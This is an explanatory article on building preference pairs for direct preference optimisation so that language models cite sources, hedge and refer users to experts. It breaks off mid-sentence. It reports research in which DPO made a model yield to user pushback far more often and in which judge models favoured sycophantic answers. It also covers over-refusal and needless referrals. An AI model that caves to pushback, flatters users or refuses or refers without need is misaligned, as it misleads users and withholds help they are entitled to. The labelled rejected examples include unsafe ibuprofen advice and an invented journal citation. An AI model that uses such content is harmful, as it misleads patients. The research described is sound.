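# Preference pairs for teaching language models to cite sources, hedge and refer to experts through direct preference optimisation

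## From a written rule to a training pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it answers. Each example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have since used it to adjust tone and to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and follow the rules of conduct of fields such as medicine, law and finance.

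A written rule of that last kind is a domain policy, and three of them matter here. A citation policy requires the model to attribute its claims to a source the reader can check. A hedging policy requires it to include a hedge, which is wording that states its uncertainty, when an error could do harm. A referral policy requires it to send the user to a doctor, lawyer or adviser when the case needs one.

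All three apply to an ordinary question: "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" Suppose that the user has pasted in the leaflet that came with the blood thinner. A chosen response, made up for illustration, might read:

> According to the leaflet you pasted, you shouldn't take ibuprofen with this medicine because the two together raise the risk of bleeding. Your risk depends on things I don't know, such as your dose and other conditions. It's best to ask your pharmacist, or the doctor who prescribed the blood thinner, before you take any.

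And the rejected one:

> Yes, that's fine. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller and most people have no trouble with it. Stick to the dose on the packet and take it with food.

The second response breaks all three policies. It cites no source, gives an unqualified yes where a mistake could cause a bleed, and doesn't refer the user to an expert.

### The earlier method

The simplest way to teach the better answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. SFT has no rejected response, so nothing in its data marks the breezy "yes" as a mistake. Rafailov and colleagues describe the method that DPO was designed to replace, which adds two phases after SFT. In the first, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt, human labellers pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers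 higher. In the second, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure works, but it involves training several networks and sampling new text throughout, and it is often unstable.

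### From comparisons to a loss

Both methods rest on the same assumption about how people choose. R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

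Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula is a simplification because it puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, although a pharmacist and an anxious patient may well rank two answers about ibuprofen differently, both for good reasons.

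DPO removes the reward model by a substitution. The reinforcement-learning problem above (maximise the score, minus a penalty for drift) has a known exact solution. In the ideal model, the probability of a response equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by beta, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Beta is the number that sets how heavy the drift penalty is. One can turn this equation around and solve it for the score:

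$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) is the rescaling constant, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical in both and cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down, averaged over all pairs:

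$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here y_w is the chosen response (w for "winner") and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. A response's log-ratio, ρ(y), is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Subtracting the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen response's and multiplying the result by beta gives the margin. The logistic function converts the margin into the probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.

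A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens. In the ibuprofen pair, every word contributes to that sum, including those outside the sentence about the pharmacist.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to the baseline's 58% of the time.

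### One pair in numbers

Partway through training, with beta at 0.1, the chosen response in the ibuprofen pair might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The rejected response might have a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The gap is 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Before the first training step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. The loss for this pair has therefore fallen by about a third.

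Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push depends on beta times a weight, σ(−margin), which is the probability that the model's current scores still give to the wrong order. The weight shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin | Gap between log-ratios (beta 0.1) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
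| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore dominate the training, and pairs that it already orders well have almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones can make a model's text degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin of 0.5, even though the chosen response would be less probable than before training.

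Beta is the setting that developers adjust. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, calls a high beta conservative and says that a larger beta makes weight updates smaller. That is true only once a gap has opened between the log-ratios. At a margin of zero the push is half of beta, so with a high beta the push starts harder but fades sooner. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratios have to move 20 apart at a beta of 0.1 but only 4 apart at 0.5. No value is standard. The guide recommends starting at around 1, but its sample job uses 0.1. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, chose 0.5 for a family of Japanese and English models, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, chose 0.1 for a small Chinese and English one.

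### What the loss leaves out

The inputs to the DPO loss are a prompt, two responses, a label for the better one, and the reference model. They do not include the domain policy. Even if a hospital wrote forty pages on when to refer a patient and followed them carefully in choosing the better responses, the model would not be trained on those pages. It can learn the policy only to the extent that the policy can be inferred from the differences between chosen and rejected responses.

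The sample code in OpenAI's guide shows how a written rule can become a training pair. A fictional company wants cheerful customer support, so for each customer question the code queries a model twice, once with instructions to be "outrageously friendly and enthusiastic" and once with instructions to be terse and impolite. The training record leaves out both instructions and contains a neutral line ("You are a customer-support assistant."), the question, and the two answers. The company's rule is now represented by the contrast between a reply with emojis and a curt one.

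The difference between the two responses in the ibuprofen pair fits the intended rule, "cite the leaflet, admit what you don't know, and refer risky cases to a pharmacist". It also fits "write longer answers", "never begin with yes", and "mention a pharmacist whenever someone names a drug". Even ten thousand pairs built on the same pattern can't separate these rules. Separating them requires pairs where the intended rule and its rivals favour different responses. For example, if a user asks what ibuprofen tablets are made of, the intended rule calls for a plain answer with no referral, so a pair that rejects the needless referral counts against "mention a pharmacist whenever someone names a drug".

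Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show that the difference between chosen and rejected responses can teach a model behaviour that nobody asked for. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They tested it on factual questions that it answered correctly, had the user push back, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet the preference data contained no overt examples of a model giving in to pushback. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversation, and only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact.

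The cause was mostly which models had written the two responses. In nearly half the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives way under pressure 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels on the same texts, it fell to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses of the full dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the effect came mainly from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses rather than from imitating the chosen ones.

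DPO doesn't always have this effect. The rate of yielding to pushback fell slightly at the DPO stage for another open model, Tülu-3-8B, whose developers had drawn responses from a wide pool of models and used a GPT judge to rank them. Yielding to pushback is also a general habit rather than a domain policy, but DPO uses the same loss to train both, so the warning applies directly. Reading through the pairs and finding nothing objectionable is not enough to check what a model will learn from them.

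### Why train a rule in at all

A developer could instead write the three policies into the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. A prompt can be revised in an afternoon, whereas changing a trained rule requires new pairs and a new training run. OpenAI now makes the same argument. In an email to customers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, it said that newer models follow instructions much better and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what surrounds a model rather than what is trained into it, but the quoted words are OpenAI's.

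The arguments for training a policy into the model, rather than putting it in the prompt, vary in strength. Training saves tokens, and a long policy in the prompt costs money on every call, but the saving is trivial for a policy of three sentences. Training may also help with compliance. Microsoft lists adherence to organisational policies and regulatory requirements among its reasons to fine-tune, but that isn't evidence that training achieves it more reliably than a prompt would.

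A better argument for preference pairs is that some rules are easier to apply than to write down. Li and colleagues used DPO for writing, instruction following and safety, and concluded that preference learning helps most where people can tell good answers from bad ones but can't list all the right ones. On their in-house test of just over 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, modestly improved instruction following, and barely changed knowledge and reasoning. Hedging seems to be a task where preference learning would help. A pharmacist can quickly tell whether a caveat about ibuprofen is appropriate or padding, but would struggle to write down the rule.

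A developer who publishes a model's weights also loses control of the prompt. Anyone can then run the model with any system prompt or none, and only trained behaviour is passed on with the weights. Trying a prompt first makes sense when the rule fits in a few sentences and the developer hosts a strong model. Training has more to offer for small models, published weights, and judgements that are hard to write down, and a developer can use both.

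### Where DPO stands in practice

OpenAI is phasing out DPO as a service. Under its timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is shut down, and OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for 14 January 2027, eight days after the last day for creating training jobs.

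Other hosts still offer DPO. Microsoft (2026) published a walkthrough of DPO on its Foundry platform in February. It has also set a retirement date of 31 March 2027 for fine-tuned deployments of one GPT-4o version, somewhat later than OpenAI's date.

DPO is much more common among developers who publish their weights. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Liu and colleagues aligned LLM-jp-4 with SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning, using roughly 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to two Swiss models after both SFT and reinforcement learning. They released the larger model after DPO but gave the smaller one another stage of training to align it with a published charter of principles.

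DPO's purpose has widened too. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses it to improve reasoning beyond what SFT can reach, by pairing good responses with deliberately bad ones so that the gap in quality is large. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applies the same method to a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The first attempt showed that a falling loss doesn't guarantee a better model, because training converged without trouble but the model was less accurate on benchmarks than it had been after SFT. DPO improved the model only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance load between the sub-networks.

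*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, skips direct preference optimisation. For open-ended quality, it uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, because the training signal then acts on what the model itself writes rather than on a fixed set of pairs.

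## Where the chosen and rejected responses come from

Developers have four common ways to make the two responses in a pair. They can ask experts to write or rank them. They can sample several responses from the model and let a second model pick the best and the worst. They can have the model answer once with the domain policy in its system prompt and once without. Or they can have a flawed response repaired. The methods vary in price and in the unwanted differences they leave between the chosen and rejected responses.

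### Experts write or rank the responses

This method needs a list of prompts, the domain policy, and people qualified to apply it. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist writes the answer she would want a patient to read. She then writes a worse one or takes one from the model. She can instead mark the better of two answers from the model, which is faster but only helps if one of them is good.

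The main drawback of writing pairs by hand is the time it takes. At ten minutes a pair, a thousand pairs take about 170 hours, not counting the time to check them. Li and colleagues built pairs by hand only for instruction-following constraints, and used models to produce the pairs for writing and safety.

Responses written by paid people aren't always better than a model's. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, compared what human tutors and models wrote to students who had made a mistake in a maths problem. GPT-4o scored each message against a teaching rubric, giving the human messages an average of 6.97 out of 10 and its own 9.40. A small Llama model scored 7.20 before training and 4.73 after SFT on the human messages. The comparison favours GPT-4o, though, because the tutors were crowd workers playing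 a part and GPT-4o scored its own messages against criteria it had seen in its prompt. When a separate model predicted whether the student would get the next step right, the human messages often did better, which Scarlatos and colleagues attributed to their concision.

### A judge model picks from several samples

A developer can build pairs from on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained. This requires prompts, the model itself, a judge model, and a rubric for the judge. Liu and colleagues made the pairs for LLM-jp-4 this way, with a separate set for each of their two models. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the model after supervised fine-tuning, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They kept a pair only if the chosen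 response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. For safety prompts, they used a five-point scale and a minimum lead of 1 point. They also dropped pairs whose responses differed too much in length.

Their helpfulness rubric covers usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. It does not specifically reward citing the leaflet, so a developer with a domain policy needs a rubric that states that policy. For example, the rubric might score whether each medical claim names a source that the user supplied, and whether the answer refers the user to a pharmacist only when necessary.

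Ranking a model's own samples can't produce a chosen response better than the best sample, so if the model never cites the leaflet unprompted, the chosen response won't either. Scarlatos and colleagues avoided this problem by taking candidate messages from human tutors, from GPT-4o with the rubric in its prompt, and from two small Llama models with a generic prompt. They scored each candidate half on the rubric and half on the predicted chance that the student would reply correctly. They formed a pair only where the combined scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.1. After DPO, their 8-billion-parameter tutor scored 9.37 on the rubric, almost level with GPT-4o, but they didn't test it on real students.

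Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that judging responses with GPT-4o for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or roughly four cents each. Licences can limit the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models for making training data because the terms of use either conflicted with their plans for an open release or left it unclear whether one was allowed.

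Labels are a further weak point, whether they come from people or models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rescored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The disagreements don't show whether the original label or the reward model was wrong, and some pairs were nearly identical. The fifth dataset, which contained only code, had fewer conflicts, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. If so, a pair in which one response has a definite fault should be easier to label than a pair that differs in general quality. Djuhera and colleagues then filtered and combined the datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the best original, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

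### The model answers with and without the policy

OpenAI's sample code for cheerful customer support used two opposing system prompts, but a domain policy needs only one. The developer puts the policy in the system prompt, asks the ibuprofen question, and keeps the answer as the chosen response. The model then answers the same question without the policy, and that answer becomes the rejected response. The training record leaves out the policy, so the model learns to follow it even when it isn't in the prompt. This method takes two generations per prompt and requires no expert or judge.

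Li and colleagues tried this method for refusing unsafe requests and compared it with using refusals from a curated, human-written collection as the chosen responses. To generate the model's own refusals, they used the system prompt to get the SFT model to refuse. The rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. They adopted the self-generated refusals.

Li and colleagues report that training towards human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier. Training towards self-generated refusals caused neither problem. The researchers attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, which was high for the human-written refusals.

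That explanation is plausible. If every chosen response contains phrasing that the model rarely uses, the phrasing separates the pairs just as well as the refusal does. However, Li and colleagues report no perplexities, refusal rates, forgetting scores or safety evaluation for either version. The two refusals in their example, both responding to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus, also differ in more than who wrote them. The human-written one apologises and invites another question, while the self-generated one explains the damage viruses do, notes that spreading them is illegal, and suggests ways to protect a computer. The stock apology would fit any prompt, so training on it could increase refusals even if a model had written it. The comparison is a reason to try self-generated responses first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity.

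The method can also only teach behaviour that the prompt produces. If the model doesn't follow the instruction to cite, the two responses won't differ in their citations. If it cites an invented study, that study ends up in the chosen response. And if the policy makes it refer everyone to a pharmacist, including people who only asked what a word means, the pairs will teach that too. Someone still has to check the chosen responses against the policy, although checking them takes less time than writing them.

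### A reviser repairs a flawed response

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model improve answers from the model being trained, with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Each prompt requires one generation and one revision. They applied the method to 32,000 prompts, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser.

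In one example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The model's answer says at one point that only two are in Paris, and the revision corrects the number. The revision also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and drops the question at the end of the answer. The researchers had asked for clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so extra changes were likely. A developer teaching a domain policy would do better to tell the reviser to change only what the policy requires.

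They compared the revised pairs with two alternatives. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged two of the model's own answers. In the other, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. They trained on each set with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero, which explicitly pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The table gives the best gain during training on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers:

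| How GPT-4 Turbo was used | DPO, June 2024 | APO-zero, June 2024 | DPO, August 2024 | APO-zero, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Judged two of the model's answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Wrote a new answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The top and bottom rows support using pairs whose responses differ in small, targeted ways. GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen responses in both, but training helped when it edited the model's answer and hurt when it wrote a new one. The case for revision over judged samples is weaker. Revised pairs did better than judged samples with APO-zero, but with ordinary DPO they did much worse on one version of the benchmark and about the same on the other.

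*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) describes building pairs in the opposite direction, for a model that extracts overlapping, unique and conflicting clauses. The developers start with the correct extraction and take the rejected response from a much smaller model. The rejected response must contain a particular kind of error, and empty outputs or outputs of a very different size don't qualify. If the small model produces nothing suitable, the developers change the correct answer just enough to make it wrong. If that also fails, they drop the prompt. This method suits a domain policy well because deleting a citation from a good answer is easier than writing a good answer.

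### How good each response needs to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that developers with a limited budget should spend it on better chosen responses rather than on more carefully selected rejected ones. They used a reward model to sort responses to the same prompts into five quality levels, then trained the Tülu 3 8B model on different combinations. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, with a correction for length. The model scored 12.7 before DPO. When the best responses were the chosen ones, it scored between 33.6 and 36.5 after DPO, regardless of the quality of the rejected ones. When the worst responses were the rejected ones, improving the chosen ones raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

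Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

They also show that DPO can amount to little more than SFT when the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones are sampled afresh from the model throughout training, beta is small, and the two responses are drawn independently. At a small beta, the weight on every pair stays near one half, so each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down about equally hard. But the model samples the rejected responses in proportion to their probability, and pushing them all down in that proportion has no effect on average because the probabilities must still add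 up to one. This leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, as in SFT, plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

The experimental results support this. Starting from one dataset, this form of DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 18.7. Starting from the other, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8. Blank and colleagues found that DPO increased models' tendency to yield to pushback far more than SFT did. Their finding is compatible with these results because the rejected responses in their data came from other models.

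These conditions nearly hold when the chosen response is an expert's answer and the rejected one is the model's ordinary answer, or when the chosen response is generated with the policy prompt and the rejected one without it. Anyone using either kind of pair should therefore also run SFT on the chosen responses alone. If the results match those from DPO, the rejected responses have added little. Revised pairs are different because the chosen response is an edit of the rejected one, so the two aren't independent.

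Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones it trained on. Geng and colleagues found that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are weak. They removed from a public dataset every response by a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut the average benchmark score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

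A larger test used the same Tülu 3 model as Pan and colleagues. It took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 pairs. Using the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the chosen responses and an even smaller model for the rejected ones still raised the average to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself averages only 45.8.

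The two sets of results partly agree. Geng and colleagues also found that better chosen responses help, but only until they match what the model can already write. The benefit of a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses levels off too, at about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses may be below the model's own level, where better ones would still help. Even their weakest combination, low-quality responses paired with the worst ones, doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. The two papers still disagree about very good chosen responses, possibly because Pan and colleagues rely mainly on one benchmark while Geng and colleagues average over many.

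A rejected response can also be too good. When Geng and colleagues paired chosen answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models in the same family, training made the Tülu model worse, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. They suspect the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

Both teams measured general ability, not adherence to a domain policy. A model can't learn to cite sources from a pair of answers that both omit them, however high the answers score. For a domain policy, the safest reading is that the chosen response must follow the policy and be written about as well as the model already writes. Once a response meets both conditions, an expert's time is probably better spent checking for invented citations than improving the prose.

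### Four ways to spoil the ibuprofen answer

The chosen ibuprofen response has three sentences. The first cites the leaflet, the second admits what the model doesn't know, and the third refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor. Changing one sentence and leaving the other two alone gives a rejected response with a single fault. The journal in the second row is made up:

| Fault | Replacement sentence in the rejected response | What the pair can teach |
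|---|---|---|
| No source | "You shouldn't take ibuprofen with this medicine because the two together raise the risk of bleeding." | Say where the claim comes from |
| Invented source | "According to a 2019 study in the *Journal of Anticoagulant Safety*, you shouldn't take ibuprofen with this medicine because the two together raise the risk of bleeding." | Cite the document the user supplied, not one that doesn't exist |
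| False certainty | "You will have a bleed if you take even one tablet, whatever your dose and other conditions." | Admit what the model can't know about this user |
| No referral | "It's best to keep the leaflet with your medicines so that you can check it again later." | Send the user to someone who can assess the risk |

The pairs work better together than alone. From the no-source pair, the model could learn just to begin with "According to", even if it then cites a made-up study. The invented-source pair prevents this because both of its responses begin that way. The falsely certain sentence errs on the side of caution so that the model can't treat certainty and permissiveness as the same fault. The sentence that replaces the referral is nearly as long as the original, so length barely distinguishes the two responses.

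The position of the change also affects what contributes to the margin. In the no-referral pair, the first two sentences are identical in both responses, so their probabilities cancel and only the last sentence affects the margin. In the no-source pair, the responses differ at the start, so every later word follows a different opening and the cancellation is only approximate.

By contrast, the rejected response that began "Yes, that's fine" broke every rule, so the model can rank that pair correctly using any one of the differences. Once it does, the pair has less weight in training, even if the model hasn't learned to cite sources.

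A rejected response with several faults is still useful if it is what the model actually says, since that is the behaviour to correct. Single-fault responses carry their own risk, because they are good answers apart from one sentence, and Geng and colleagues' results suggest that rejecting good answers can do harm. A sensible set would include both kinds, using the single-fault pairs to teach the model which differences matter.

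### Marking where the rule stops

All four single-fault pairs favour more citation, more doubt or more referral. Geng and colleagues showed that pairs which always favour more of something can teach a model to increase it without teaching it how much is enough. They took a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headers per answer and built pairs in which the chosen response had three headers and the rejected one had two. SFT on the three-header responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a header. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headers, it barely changed.

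A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain the overshoot. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently and training runs until the loss can fall no further, the model ends up with

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of finding a response among the chosen and the rejected responses to that prompt. Suppose that for one prompt the reference model refers the user to a pharmacist 20% of the time, and that 60% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones contain a referral. With beta at 1, the trained model refers 60% of the time, matching the chosen responses. With beta at 0.1, the ratio π_w/π_l is raised to the tenth power and the model refers more than 99.99% of the time. Real training stops well short of this limit, but including some chosen responses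 without a referral still does not guarantee that the model will refer people at a sensible rate.

The remedy is to add overuse pairs, in which the rejected response applies the domain policy where it isn't needed. If the same user asks what "anticoagulant" means in the leaflet, the chosen response says that it is a medicine that makes blood clot less easily. The rejected response says the same and adds that it's best to ask a pharmacist. The other two policies need overuse pairs too. If the user asks whether ibuprofen is a painkiller, the chosen response is a plain yes and the rejected one is "it may be, in some cases". If the user asks for their own sentence to be shortened, the rejected response adds a citation to it.

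These pairs teach most when the prompts are similar but the rule requires different responses. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes such pairs for a model that plays a pupil with a misconception, such as adding the numerators and denominators to work out 1/2 + 1/4. If the teacher's comment addresses the mistake, by telling the pupil to find a common denominator, the simulated pupil should respond to it. If the teacher only says to try again, or brings up multiplication, the pupil should keep the misconception. The rejected responses to these unhelpful comments are mostly ones in which the model gave the right answer anyway. A model that changes its answer after every comment therefore can't rank all the pairs correctly.

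The two questions about the leaflet work in the same way. Both involve the same medicine and document, but only one answer needs to refer the user to a pharmacist.

Overuse pairs can be easy to make. A model with the policy in its system prompt will often apply it to questions that don't need it. Those answers can serve as the rejected responses, and the model's ordinary answers as the chosen ones. None of these experiments shows how many overuse pairs a set needs, so developers have to test the trained model on both plain and risky questions and count needless referrals as well as missing ones.

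## What the training learns from the difference

DPO can teach the wrong behaviour even when every pair is labelled correctly. The chosen responses may share a feature that the domain policy doesn't require, such as length, and the model may learn that feature instead of the policy. Training can also widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely, so that the model writes something that resembles neither.

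### Length, formality and stock phrases

Such a shared feature is a confound, and domain policies easily produce confounds because citing, hedging and referring all add words. The chosen ibuprofen response has 55 words, while the rejected one beginning "Yes, that's fine" has 28. The chosen response also sounds more careful, and phrases like "ask your pharmacist" soon turn up in every chosen response in a dataset.

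Length is the most familiar confound in DPO, and Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty for it in 2024. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They studied reward models and judge models, not models trained with DPO.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to show more of that feature, then rewrote the result back into a plain version, so that both answers in the comparison had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Their preferences were closest to people's on the pairs for lists.

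The imbalance in the reward models' training data was often slight. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair used jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time, barely more than chance. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. These counts don't prove that the imbalance caused the bias, since jargon in real answers comes with other qualities, but they suggest that a dataset can look nearly balanced and still produce a strong preference.

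The finding probably applies to DPO, which also learns from preference pairs. A judge model can also introduce a confound earlier, when it labels the pairs. The judge models in the study preferred the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

### Removing a confound

The simplest way to reduce length differences is to drop pairs whose responses differ too much in length. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues excluded any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The ibuprofen pair above would almost certainly be excluded, since its ratio in words is nearly 2. But this cap still allows the chosen responses to be consistently longer. If every chosen response is 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, every pair passes, and a model could still identify every chosen response by picking the longer one.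 The chosen response also needs to be the shorter one in about half the pairs.

A length penalty keeps all the pairs and changes the loss. Suppose that the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO charged α for every token. Solving it for the score as before gives the usual expression plus α times the length, so the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 27 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.27. Before the first step the pair's weight is therefore 0.43 instead of 0.50. If the rejected response is the longer one by 27 tokens, the weight is 0.57. Pairs that favour the longer answer push the model less, and pairs that favour the shorter answer push it more.

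The evidence that Park's length penalty helps is mixed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included it as a baseline and reported length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. It scored higher than ordinary DPO on a Mistral model (6.03 to 5.14) but lower on a Llama model (6.92 to 9.37). The penalty also applies equally to a useful referral and to padding of the same length, because it is based on the number of tokens.

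Jargon and stock phrases need different pairs. One option is to put the feature in both responses, as the invented-source pair does with "According to". Some rejected responses should likewise end with "ask your pharmacist". The other option is to reverse the feature, so that only the rejected response has it. In this made-up pair, the chosen response is short and plain:

> No. The leaflet you pasted warns of bleeding if you take the two together. How likely that is depends on your dose, so I'd ask your pharmacist first.

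The rejected one is longer and sounds more expert, but it breaks all three policies:

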